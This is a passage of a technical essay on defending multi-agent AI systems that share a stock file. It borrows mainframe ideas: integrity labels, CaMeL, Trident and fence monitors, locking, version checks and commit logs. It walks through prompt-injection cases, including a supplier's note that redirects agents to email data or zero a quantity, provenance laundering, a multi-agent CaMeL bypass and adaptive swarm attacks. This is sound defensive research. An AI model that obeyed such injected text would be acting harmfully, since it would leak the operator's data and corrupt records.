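RACF's labels protect secrecy, so they let any agent read the supplier's note, which contains nothing confidential. They could still stop this theft if the layer also blocked confidential data from going to a destination with a lower label. But they wouldn't stop an agent from following an instruction in the note to set the quantity of P-100 to zero, because that change reveals nothing.

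Integrity labels record how far a value can be trusted. Kenneth Biba's model from the 1970s reverses the secrecy rule by forbidding low-integrity data to flow into high-integrity objects (Dongol 2026, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*). In its strict form, a trusted program may not read untrusted data. A milder form lets the program read the data but lowers the program's integrity to the data's level.

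The example needs integrity labels, with secrecy labels as a second barrier. The strict rule would stop the reporting agent from reading any notes, although reading them is part of its job. The milder rule fits better because it would let an agent read a supplier's text but then remove its right to take sensitive actions.

### Keep the label with the record

RACF labels whole data sets, but the stock file needs a label for each field.

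| Field of P-100 | Where the value came from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Part number | Warehouse manager | Trusted |
| Quantity | Agents, through a tool that accepts only whole numbers | Untrusted, but can only be a number |
| Note | Supplier, through the ordering agent | Untrusted |

The layer has to write these labels itself, because an agent that has read a malicious note could mislabel its output. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a signed entry that links stored text to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that produced it.

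A signature alone is not enough, because the ordering agent did write the note and a check on the writer would accept it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore also stores a list of the earlier entries that influenced each new one. If any of those earlier entries came from outside, the new entry can inherit the untrusted label, and the system refuses sensitive actions that depend on it.

Labels are easily lost when a model rewrites text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that condense their history into short memories and drop the wording that would have revealed an injection. The supplier's request might become "Stock counts are confirmed by mailing the list to this address", which reads like a warehouse procedure.

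The sources of a sum computed by a conventional program are easy to trace, but when a language model summarizes the manager's request and five suppliers' notes, any word of the summary may depend on any of them. The safe choice is to give the whole summary the label of its least trusted source. But if every later text inherits that label, almost everything soon becomes untrusted and the agents can do little, a problem researchers call *label creep*.

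The alternative is to estimate how much each source influenced the output and ignore weak influences. Ouyang and Hou show how this can fail over several rewrites. They assume that the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewrite, which makes it about 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore count the source's influence through the fourth rewrite but ignore it at the fifth.

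With a suitable threshold, the system stopped all three kinds of attack in a scripted test without a live model, while signatures alone stopped one kind. A small test with a live model tried six banking attacks on a deliberately vulnerable setup. All six succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with it.

Sometimes an agent needs to use an untrusted value, such as a supplier's new address. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a handle to such a value until a person or a checking model confirms the exact text for a particular tool. Machine-checked proofs show that unconfirmed text cannot reach a sensitive action, and no attack succeeded on a benchmark where attacks plant text in one session and trigger it in a later one.

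However, the agent doesn't ask the manager to confirm combinations. If the manager has confirmed a supplier's address for `send_email` and, separately, the text of the stock list for the same tool, the agent can email the list to that supplier without asking again.

### CaMeL: plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* For the nightly report, it would work as follows:

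1. A *privileged model* receives the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no records. It writes a short program that reads the records, has them summarised and emails the summary to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and holds the records in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
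4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the arguments came from. It can refuse, for example, to send private data to someone who may not read it.

The supplier's note can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email or change the address.

This protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with no extra data policies. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator directed both. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

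The first two plans were unaffected. But the coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and passes only the instructions to the receiving planner. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separation, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The 0.2% probably understates the danger of running CaMeL separately in each agent, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

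The warehouse's layer should therefore deliver the note with its label and never paste it into another agent's instructions.

### Trident: let the text answer narrow questions

CaMeL has to write its program before it reads anything, so it struggles with a request such as "Deal with what the supplier's note asks for". *Trident* (2026) lets an agent revise its plan as it learns more, but limits what untrusted text can tell it. It divides the work among three models and a *monitor*, which is ordinary software:

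1. The *policy writer* turns the user's request into rules for the task, within limits set by an administrator. It never receives untrusted text or the planner's requests.
2. The *planner* chooses each action. Untrusted text appears to it only as a sealed handle.
3. The *data reader* reads the text but has no tools. It answers the planner's questions, such as "Does the note report a delay?" or "Which of our three suppliers sent it?"
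4. The monitor passes on answers that come from a short fixed list. It seals free text behind another handle, which the planner can put into an email without reading it.
5. The monitor checks every tool call. If a call breaks the task's rules but not the administrator's, the user decides, with the untrusted parts marked.

The monitor also checks the label on each argument. It may accept a payment amount from an untrusted invoice, up to a cap, but require the account number to come from the company's vendor records. It treats whatever an earlier agent task wrote as untrusted, so the supplier's note is still untrusted the next day.

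Each answer gives the attacker some influence, which can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Other signals, such as a failed call, also count toward the total. If the user's inputs and the models' random choices are held fixed, an allowance of *b* bits lets the attacker steer the agent into at most 2^*b* different sequences of visible actions. With an allowance of zero, the text cannot change what the agent does.

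*Trident* includes a machine-checked proof of this limit, but in practice it is loose. The median run on its harder benchmark used at least 24 bits, enough for about 17 million sequences. Even one bit can do harm if the rules permit a harmful choice. The main tests set no effective cap, so the results below come from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals.

The comparison includes two other designs, FIDES and Progent. FIDES labels data and hides untrusted values from the planner. Progent has a model write permissions for the task and update them as tool results arrive. ReplanInject is a new set of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, untrusted content determines part of the plan. All figures are for runs of GPT-4.1 under attack and assume that the user approves every request.

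| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 56.9% | 68.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 3.1% | 46.0% | 6.5% | 36.6% |
| Progent | 4.6% | 64.0% | 33.1% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 0.1% | 64.0% | 4.1% | 54.2% |

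CaMeL and FIDES were at least as safe as Trident, but they completed few of the tasks that depend on untrusted content. In nearly half of its ReplanInject runs, CaMeL blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent reads tool results when it updates its policy, so an injection could widen the agent's permissions.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more of the ReplanInject tasks than Trident (75.2% versus 64.4%), but it asked the user more often.

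No attack on Trident succeeded in ReplanInject if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Yan's participants approved 40% of the actions outside their tasks, which suggests that real users would fall between the two extremes. Trident cost 10 to 24 cents per run, about four times as much as Progent with GPT-4.1. When the untrusted content decided which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of tasks under attack, depending on the model.

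### Withdraw tools after an untrusted read

A simpler monitor lets the agent read the note but takes away its dangerous tools when it reads it. Dongol (2026) calls this a *fence* in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. It works like Biba's milder rule, since reading untrusted data reduces what the reader may do.

Dongol judges an agent by comparing it with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing about secrets from it that the imaginary agent wouldn't also have revealed. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore pass, but it fails if an injection makes it include a password reset code.

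The main theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With this monitor, injections reveal no extra information, regardless of the plan, the planted text or how often the model follows injected instructions. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematics.

The timing matters because the model can act on the text any time after reading it. Suppose the reporting agent must read the supplier's note and a confidential price list, and the monitor can withdraw `send_email` at different points.

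| Order of steps | What an injected email could reveal |
|---|---|
| Read note, read prices, withdraw email | The prices, and anything already in the agent's memory |
| Read note, withdraw email, read prices | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Withdraw email, read note, read prices | Nothing |

Withdrawing email just before the agent reads the prices is not enough, because the agent may already hold other secrets, perhaps from an earlier session, and the note can make it send those first. The monitor can safely restore email access only in a fresh session that retains nothing from the note.

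The theorem has conditions that the warehouse doesn't yet meet:

- A trusted planner must fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The proof excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as the warehouse's do.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read must go through the monitor.
- Each injected instruction may trigger only one call, and the model's decision about when to obey may not depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies.
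- The attacker must not be able to see refusals, which can leak information themselves.
- The system must classify its sources correctly. If the layer labels the note by its last writer, the ordering agent, the read counts as trusted and the email tool stays available.

An injection can also cause harmful actions that leak nothing. Dongol's companion paper adds an integrity test, which lets the attacker cause only those sequences of actions that the never-obeying agent could also take on some untrusted input. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. An injection that adds a second payment fails the test, because the plan makes only one. An injection that changes the payee passes, because an ordinary invoice could have named the same payee. A plan can therefore pass the test and still be unwise. For example, if the reporting agent's plan took the manager's address from a stock record,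 a supplier could redirect the report without any injection.

The paper also defines *robustness*, which requires the same runs of the never-obeying agent to account for both the leaks and the actions. This catches a fault that the separate tests miss. Suppose a support desk uses a model to check customers' passwords, and an attacker writes "you have verified me". The separate tests find nothing wrong, because an honest customer with the right password would have received the same reply. But the attacker can use the same message for every customer, which no honest message would allow. Comparing passwords in ordinary code fixes this.

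Dongol proves that the fence passes all three tests under similar conditions, but the fence also blocks useful work. In a model of an AgentDojo banking task, it stops both the fraudulent payment and the payment of the user's own bill. A list of approved payees allows the bill payment and blocks payments to strangers, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

The two papers prove results about models of agents but do not benchmark the fence. Tests of FIDES give some idea of how much the fence might reduce task completion, since Dongol equates one version of it with a FIDES policy. In *Trident*'s tests without attacks, FIDES completed 25.8% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 82.5% for an agent without a defence.

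A fence on `send_email` would stop the nightly report, because the agent has to send it after reading the notes. The warehouse could instead use a model without tools to summarise the notes, and ordinary code to send the summary to the manager's fixed address once a night. The supplier could still make the summary misleading, so the email should mark it as untrusted in case the manager has an agent that reads mail.

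### Filters and better-trained models

Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in data, or filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. Neither approach needs a fixed plan, labels or a policy for each task, and training has made great progress. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any other defence resisted every AgentDojo attack and completed 86.8% of the tasks, more than it did with Trident (82.4%) or CaMeL (50.8%). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the human-written attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

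Older and weaker models do worse. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several developers, and an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model.

Tests with fixed attacks also overstate how well a defence works, because a real attacker can adapt. Kurakin and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve defences in 2025 and raised attack success from nearly zero to over 90%. The attack that Kurakin's team developed uses groups of agents that write injections, test them on the target model, and share notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attack aims to trigger a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging a patient's vital signs while the user books a tutor, so a model can't resist it just by recognising that an action is dangerous.

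The team found that a capable enough attacker could reliably fool even models that had seemed robust, and that models became easier to fool as the attacking model improved. The team had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and their attackers received a score after every attempt. A supplier wouldn't get such scores from the warehouse, but could practise on the same model if it is publicly available.

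Filters have similar trouble and can interfere more with useful work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Checks outside the model have held up better so far, but the evidence is limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a single handwritten adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Progent did much worse on ReplanInject. The strongest adaptive attack on Trident disguised the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested. It succeeded in 10.0% of runs when the user approved everything, and in none when the user rejected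 the attacker's calls.

A resistant model is still useful because it will ignore most malicious notes, so the manager will get fewer approval requests. But the warehouse shouldn't rely on the model to protect the stock list when sending the report to a fixed address is so easy.

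## Order concurrent reads and writes

Agents that follow good instructions can still damage the stock file by working on it at the same time. In the collision described earlier, the ordering agent and the returns agent both read a quantity of 40 for P-100. The ordering agent takes out 5 parts and writes 35, and then the returns agent puts back 3 and writes 43. The correct quantity is 38, so the record overstates the stock by 5 parts, and neither agent has received an error.

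This is a *lost update*. The returns agent's policy does not block it, because the policy allows a quantity up to 10 higher than the stored one, and 43 is only 8 higher than 35.

### What VSAM leaves to the programs

VSAM can lose updates in the same way when programs have separate buffers. Because it reads and writes whole control intervals, it can also lose a change to a record that the other program never touched. If one program changes P-100 while another changes P-101 in the same interval, the later write replaces the other program's change with an old copy of the record. IBM's *Sharing VSAM Data Sets* explains that VSAM can guarantee a program exclusive use of an interval only within one control block structure, the set of tables and buffers through which it handles an open data set. Programs with separate structures have to arrange exclusive use themselves.

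How much they have to arrange depends on the share option. *Read integrity* guarantees that a record is current when a program reads it, and *write integrity* guarantees that a completed update does not disappear. For programs that do not use record-level sharing (RLS), IBM divides the responsibility as follows.

| Share option | Who may use the data set at once | Who ensures read integrity | Who ensures write integrity |
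|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number of readers, or one program that reads and writes | VSAM | VSAM |
| 2 | Any number of readers and one writer | The readers | VSAM |
| 3 | Any number of readers and writers | The programs | The programs |
| 4 | As option 3, but VSAM refreshes the buffers for direct access on each request | The programs | The programs |

Option 4 would not have kept the stock count correct, since both agents could read the current value of 40 and one could still overwrite the other's update. Under options 3 and 4, a program that updates a record must hold its ENQ claim from before the read until after the write. Programs that only read must either find out which of their buffers are out of date or refresh them all on every request.

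Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an early design at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Agents of equal rank chose their own work and recorded it in a shared file, protected by a lock that they had to take and release themselves. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or tried to take it when they were not allowed to, and more prompting did not help. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. According to an earlier post by Cursor, some agents updated the file without taking the lock.

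Cursor was using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at the time, and newer models may handle locks better. But the locks would still work only if every agent remembered them. An attacker could also leave a note telling an agent to take the lock and keep it, which would stop everyone else's work. The layer should therefore take and release any locks itself, as the RLS server does.

### How record-level sharing orders two updates

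Under share options 1 and 2, a second program cannot open the stock file for update until the first has closed it. RLS lets both open it and makes them take turns over individual records. The handbook *VSAM Demystified* (IBM, 2022) describes how the SMSVSAM servers on several mainframe systems coordinate through a *coupling facility*, which holds locks and data that the systems share.

Suppose the ordering program runs on system A and the returns program on system B, which already has a copy of the record in a buffer.

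1. The ordering program issues a GET for update on P-100. The server on A takes an exclusive lock on that record in the coupling facility and returns 40.
2. The returns program issues a GET for update on the same record. Because of the lock, its request waits.
3. The ordering program issues a PUT with 35. The coupling facility marks the copy in system B's buffer as invalid.
4. The ordering program commits, which makes its change permanent, and the server releases the lock.
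5. The returns program's GET resumes. The server on B tests its buffer, finds it invalid, and fetches the current data from the coupling facility or the disk. The program receives 35, adds 3 and writes 38.

The lock would not be enough without the invalidation, because the returns program would wait for the lock and then read 40 from the old buffer. IBM's *Read-Sharing Integrity across KSDS CI and CA Splits* (2014) describes another problem that the buffer test solves. When a control interval fills up, VSAM moves some of its records to another interval. A program that reads without RLS may miss the moved records, since the writer cannot invalidate the reader's buffers.

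The server derives each lock's name from the record's key, so another program can update P-101 in the meantime. But if the lock table is too small, locks on different records can map to the same entry, and one program waits briefly until the server determines there is no real conflict.

This coordination takes processor time. In a one-machine test, IBM measured an extra 8.20 milliseconds per transaction compared with sending all requests to a single CICS region that owned the files. That could matter to a busy payment system, but it would be negligible for an agent that takes a minute to decide what to write.

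The text an agent's model works from is a kind of buffer that no server can refresh. Once the returns agent has read 40, that number stays in the text even after the record changes. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes borrowing the mainframe's approach. When a shared document changes, the software would send agents a short notice that their copies are invalid, and each agent would fetch the new version only when it needed it.

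In simulations of four workloads, this used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than sending every agent the full document at every step, which would save a lot of money. But the model could still use the old text in its context, so the layer also has to check the write.

### Three settings for reading

RLS lets a program choose how careful a read should be. IBM defines three settings:

- **No read integrity** takes no lock. The program may read a change that another program later undoes, although the server still refreshes invalid buffers.
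- **Consistent read** takes a shared lock, which many readers can hold at once but which conflicts with a writer's exclusive lock. The read waits until any unfinished change is either permanent or undone.
- **Consistent read explicit** works the same way but keeps the shared lock until the reader's transaction ends, so nobody can change or delete the record before then. Only transactions under CICS or DFSMStvs, IBM's transaction service for batch programs, can use it.

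For the nightly report, consistent read is probably enough. Without it, the manager might see 35 for an order that the ordering program then cancelled. The warehouse would have to request consistent read, because IBM's *Using read integrity options in your application program* (2014) lists the default for DFSMStvs as no read integrity.

Consistent read does not prevent the lost update. It releases its lock after the read, so two agents can both read a current value of 40 and then write 35 and 43 in turn. The stock file's tools have this weakness if `read_record` locks the record only while reading and `update_record` locks it only while writing. Each tool would look safe if tested alone. A mainframe program avoids this by reading for update, which holds the exclusive lock from the GET to the end of the change.

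Even the strictest setting locks only records that exist. If the reporting program lists every part with fewer than ten in stock, another program can add a part that belongs on the list, and the reporting program will see it if it reads the records again. Database specialists call such a record a *phantom*. Agents often begin by listing everything in a folder or a system, so they are likely to encounter phantoms.

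### When callers wait for each other

Locks can also cause a *deadlock*, in which programs wait for each other and none can continue. This happens if one agent has locked P-100 and needs P-101 while another has locked P-101 and needs P-100. It can also happen with a single record. If two programs hold shared locks on P-100 under consistent read explicit and both then try to update it, each waits for the other to release its lock.

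SMSVSAM checks for deadlocks at an interval the installation sets. When it finds one, it ends one of the waiting requests with an error code, and the program that made the request has to handle the error. A conventional program can have a tested routine for this, but an agent has to work out what to do.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested how well agents avoid deadlock by themselves. They used a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. When all the agents acted at once and could not communicate, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs.

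With only 20 or 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from chance, and the count includes runs that ran out of time. All five models date from 2025. The more useful finding is that the rate changed easily. No runs ended in deadlock when the prompt specified which fork each Gemini agent should pick up first, based on its seat. Three rounds of messages before each move had the same effect, but a single round left the rate at 87%.

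The layer can enforce such a rule itself instead of putting it in a prompt. If one tool call names both parts, the layer can always lock the part with the lower number first. Then no two calls can wait for each other, regardless of what the agents have read.

### When the caller thinks for a minute

RLS works well because mainframe programs usually finish quickly. If each program holds the lock on P-100 for 50 milliseconds, the record can be updated up to 72,000 times an hour. If each agent holds it for 60 seconds while waiting for its model's output, the limit is 60 updates an hour, and even 30 would keep the record locked half the time.

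A time limit on locks helps only partly. If the layer releases a lock after 30 seconds and the agent writes after 60, another agent may have changed the record in between. The layer then has to detect the change and refuse the late write.

A *version check* does this without holding a lock while the agent thinks. Every record has a version number. When the returns agent reads P-100, it receives the quantity, 40, and the version number, say 7. Its update must include that version number. The layer accepts the update only if the record is still at version 7, then raises the number to 8. If the ordering agent has already changed the quantity to 35, the layer refuses the update, and the returns agent reads the new quantity and tries again. The layer needs a lock only while it compares the version numbers and writes.

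The drawback is repeated work. Suppose other callers update P-100 at random moments, an average of 30 times an hour. During a minute of thinking, the expected number of competing updates is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. For a program that takes 50 milliseconds, the chance is about 0.04%.

If every retry takes another minute, the agent needs an average of e^0.5, or about 1.6, attempts. With 120 competing updates an hour, the chance of a conflict rises to 86% and the average rises to 7.4 attempts. Version checks therefore suit records that seldom change, such as a supplier's address, but an agent might struggle to update the record for a popular part at all.

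### Say "add 3" instead of "write 43"

For quantities, the narrow `add_returned` tool and a matching one that subtracts avoid the problem. The layer can lock the record, read the current quantity, change it and release the lock in a few milliseconds. This is an *atomic operation*, meaning that no other update can come between its steps. The result is 38 whichever update runs first, no matter how long the models take.

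The operation can include a condition. "Take 5 if at least 5 remain" keeps the quantity from falling below zero, and "order 50 more if fewer than 20 remain" checks that the agent's reason for ordering still holds when the layer acts. One drawback is that adding 3 twice gives the wrong total, whereas writing 38 twice does no harm, so the layer has to recognise repeated calls.

Some changes, such as rewriting a program or a long document, cannot be reduced to a small operation. For these, software teams often give each agent its own copy, called a *branch*, and merge the changes later. The table compares the four methods.

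| Method | Result of −5 and +3 on a stock of 40 | Effect of a minute's thinking | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock from read to write | 38, after one agent waits | Others wait for the record | Quick updates by ordinary code |
| Version check | 38, after one agent retries | The agent may have to think again | Records that seldom change |
| Atomic operation | 38 | None | Counts and other simple changes |
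| Branches | A conflict between 35 and 43 | None until the merge | Source code with good tests |

A merging tool can detect that both branches changed the quantity from 40, but it can't calculate the correct total of 38 without a record of the changes, −5 and +3. Branches also don't suit a stock file because customers' orders need the real quantity all day. The warehouse should use atomic operations for quantities and version checks for notes, and should not let any agent hold a lock while its model is running.

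### Tests with agents that share state

It is unclear how often agents fail because of bad timing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many apparent communication failures are really stale reads and lost updates. Part of their evidence is a study in which 36.9% of failures came from misalignment between agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) treats such misalignment as a different class of failure, and notes that current benchmarks do not test how agents cope when they compete for shared data. The 36.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on that study's timing failures in this category, and the true share could be much lower.

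Experiments that force agents to collide give a better idea of which remedies work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten pairs of tasks from office work and cloud software repair, and ran each pair ten times under each method. In one pair, one agent had to find and fix every service running a faulty software image. The other had to create a *canary*, a trial copy of one of those services, using the image the service was running at the time.

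Without any control, the repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second agent read the name of the faulty image before the repair and built the canary from it. Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary stayed in place, ready to receive customers' traffic. No update was lost, because the agents wrote to different objects. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the correct image.

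| Method | Time for the canary pair | Canary correct? | Average speed over ten pairs, compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No control | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Version checks | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Across all ten pairs, agents without any control got the right result in 13% of runs. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, because each agent read widely at the start and then tried to change things the other had also read. Version checks caused 0.95 restarts per run and used 83% more tokens than running the agents one at a time.

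CoAgent fixes an order for the agents when they start and tracks what each has read. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the software notifies the later agent, whose model determines which actions to redo. In the canary case, the second agent had to change only the image and could keep the rest of its work. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so two agents cannot keep undoing each other's changes.

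These figures overstate how badly version checks would perform on the stock file. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that would collide, checked everything an agent had read, and restarted the whole task after a conflict. A returns agent that changes a single record has much less to redo.

CoAgent's speed also depends on the model's judgement. In 5 of its 100 runs, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. An agent steered by a malicious note could ignore the notice on purpose, and the notice may contain a new value written by an outsider. CoAgent is a good way to save work, but for any record where a wrong value would do serious harm, the layer still needs a check that agents cannot skip.

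*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested such a check. The system records which version of each item it has delivered to each agent, and rejects a write if anything the agent read has since changed. For example, it would reject a script written for an old database layout, even if nobody else had changed the script. In planning tasks without the check, 590 of 639 writes came from agents whose view of the data no longer matched the store. With the check, none of the 638 writes did.

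Khan also ran a stress test on S-Bus and two established databases with similar checks. The three systems refused 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes and lost no updates. This is a strong result for safety, but agents would spend most of their time retrying if 90% of writes were refused.

S-Bus also misses some of the information agents use, because they often rely on something they read several steps earlier. Within a single step, the software could observe only 26% of the items they used. Keeping the log for a whole session helps, but Khan still puts the real coverage below 70%. A layer that attaches a version number to each record it returns has the same problem, because it cannot detect which of those records influenced the model's decision.

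Most evidence on branches comes from programming. Yang and colleagues cite a system called CAID, in which a team of agents scored 63.3% with separate copies of the code and 55.5% in a shared workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents without isolating them slightly lowered the score.

Cursor's final design also gives each worker its own copy. It reached about 1,000 code changes an hour, partly because Lin's team accepted a small, steady rate of errors and left them for other agents to fix. Accepting errors works for a research project that is cleaned up before release, but not for a stock count that customers rely on all day.

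### Valid updates that do not fit together

Suppose one agent is selling off P-100 because a new model will replace it. Another agent notices that stock is low and orders 200 more. Each reads current data, changes a different record and breaks no rule. Locks and version checks may not detect the conflict, and running the agents one after the other would not help unless the second agent checked for the first one's plan.

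Coding agents have the same problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes one agent writing a function that returns a list while another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure. The two edits merge without a conflict, but the program fails. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), an automatic check of the code's structure found only 62.9% of the conflicts it was looking for, which suggests, according to the paper, that many failures come from the code's meaning rather than its structure. According to *Before the Pull Request* (2026), agents can also duplicate work, for example by picking up the same task or repeating a fix that a colleague has already made.

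Preserving every update can make a shared text more contradictory. When Khan had several agents write one text, a language model judged the result contradictory in all the runs that used S-Bus's check and in 85.6% of the runs where later writes replaced earlier ones. The check had kept every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed.

Agents have to settle such conflicts before they start, but do not always do so unprompted. In early versions of *CooperBench* (2026), many agents began to coordinate only after they had started writing code. Once told in the prompt that someone would merge their branches later, most agents coordinated while planning.

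Software can also do the planning. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares three approaches in nine scripted scenarios. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four succeeded with a system that warned agents about conflicts, and all nine succeeded with a planner that scheduled conflicting work at different times. When agents worked at the same time, the warnings failed because they arrived after the edits. Scheduling requires knowing in advance what each agent will touch, which is easier for the warehouse's fixed jobs than for an assistant that decides as it goes.

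*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that every action declare what it reads, what it writes and what it assumes. The warehouse could do a simple version of this by adding a status field to each part's record. The agent selling off P-100 would have to set the field to "discontinued" before it started, and the purchasing tool would check the field in the same atomic operation that places an order. The layer could then reject the order for 200 new parts without having to interpret either agent's plan, but someone has to anticipate each such conflict and add a field for it.

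## Commit, undo and recover from failures

Locks and version checks keep updates from conflicting, but they don't deal with work that stops halfway. For example, the returns agent might add three units of part P-100 to the stock file and crash before it refunds the customer. To finish or reverse the return, the layer needs a record of how far the agent got, which mainframes keep in logs.

### Logs and two-phase commit

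An installation can define a data set as *recoverable*, so that a program's changes to it either all become permanent or all disappear. A group of changes that stand or fall together is a *unit of work*. With record-level sharing (RLS), three pieces of software divide the job:

- SMSVSAM locks each changed record until the unit of work ends. It does not log the changes.
- CICS logs its own transactions' changes, and commits or undoes them.
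- DFSMStvs, also called Transactional VSAM, does the same for batch programs. Without it, a batch program can read a recoverable data set through RLS but cannot update it, because nothing would log the changes.

The *undo log* holds each record as it was before a change. If a transaction fails, CICS writes the old version back. The *forward-recovery log* holds the new versions, in case a disk fails or the data set is damaged. IBM's recovery guide for CICS tells installations to restore the latest backup and then reapply every logged change made since.

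A unit of work can also span several systems. Suppose an ordering program takes five of P-100 out of the stock file and adds the order to a separate database. *Two-phase commit* keeps the two in step:

1. A coordinator asks each system to prepare. Each one logs enough to either finish or undo its change, and promises to do whichever the coordinator decides.
2. If every system agrees, the coordinator logs the decision to commit and tells them all to go ahead. If any system refuses, they all undo their changes.

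A system that has promised and then loses contact with the coordinator is *in doubt*. It can't safely commit or undo its changes alone, because the other system may have done the opposite. A setting for the transaction determines whether CICS keeps the record locked until contact returns or decides at once and risks a mismatch. In a simulated failure in IBM's guide, a unit of work has been in doubt for nearly 14 minutes, and three other tasks have failed to update its record.

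### When the caller dies

Suppose the ordering program changes P-100 from 40 to 35, but its CICS region (the running copy of CICS that it works in) fails before the program commits. SMSVSAM converts the program's lock into a *retained lock*. According to IBM's *Locks*, this protects the record and spares other programs a long wait. If the returns program asks for P-100, it immediately gets the response LOCKED, while programs that need P-101 carry on as usual.

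When the region restarts, CICS reads its log backwards, finds the unfinished unit of work, writes 40 back and releases the lock. It does this while accepting new work.

The region may also have failed after taking a lock but before logging anything. CICS can safely release such an *orphan lock* because it logs a record's old version before changing the record. If there is no log entry, the record was not changed.

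Only the failed region can recover the record correctly, because its log holds the old value and shows which work was unfinished. Another program would read 35 and could not tell whether it was final. Suppose the returns program could ignore the lock and add 3, making 38. When the failed region restarted, it would write back 40, erasing the return and leaving the quantity at 40 instead of 43.

### When the server dies, and when the locks go too

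If an SMSVSAM server fails, the servers on other systems convert its locks into retained locks. CICS keeps running, but new requests to RLS data sets get errors. Unfinished units of work fail when they next try to use RLS. CICS can't undo their changes while the server is down, so it sets those units of work aside with their log records. The server normally restarts itself and notifies CICS, which then retries the undo. If the decision to commit had already been made and only the release of locks failed, CICS automatically retries the commit, as IBM's *Commit-failed recovery* explains.

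The coupling facility holds the locks in a table called the lock structure. If the lock structure fails, the servers try to rebuild it from their own copies of the locks. If they succeed, the failure is invisible to CICS. Otherwise, all the servers stop and restart, and the affected data sets enter a state called *lost locks*.

Bohling points out that lost locks block access to the whole data set, rather than to one record as a retained lock does. SMSVSAM has lost the information about which records had unfinished changes, but it keeps a list on disk of the regions that had the data set open for update. IBM's *Performing lost locks recovery for failed units of work* requires each of those regions to commit or undo all its unfinished work on the data set and report that it is done. Other programs can use the data set only after the last region has reported. In IBM's *Example of recovery using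 data set backup*, a restart with a new lock structure leaves 45 data sets with lost locks.

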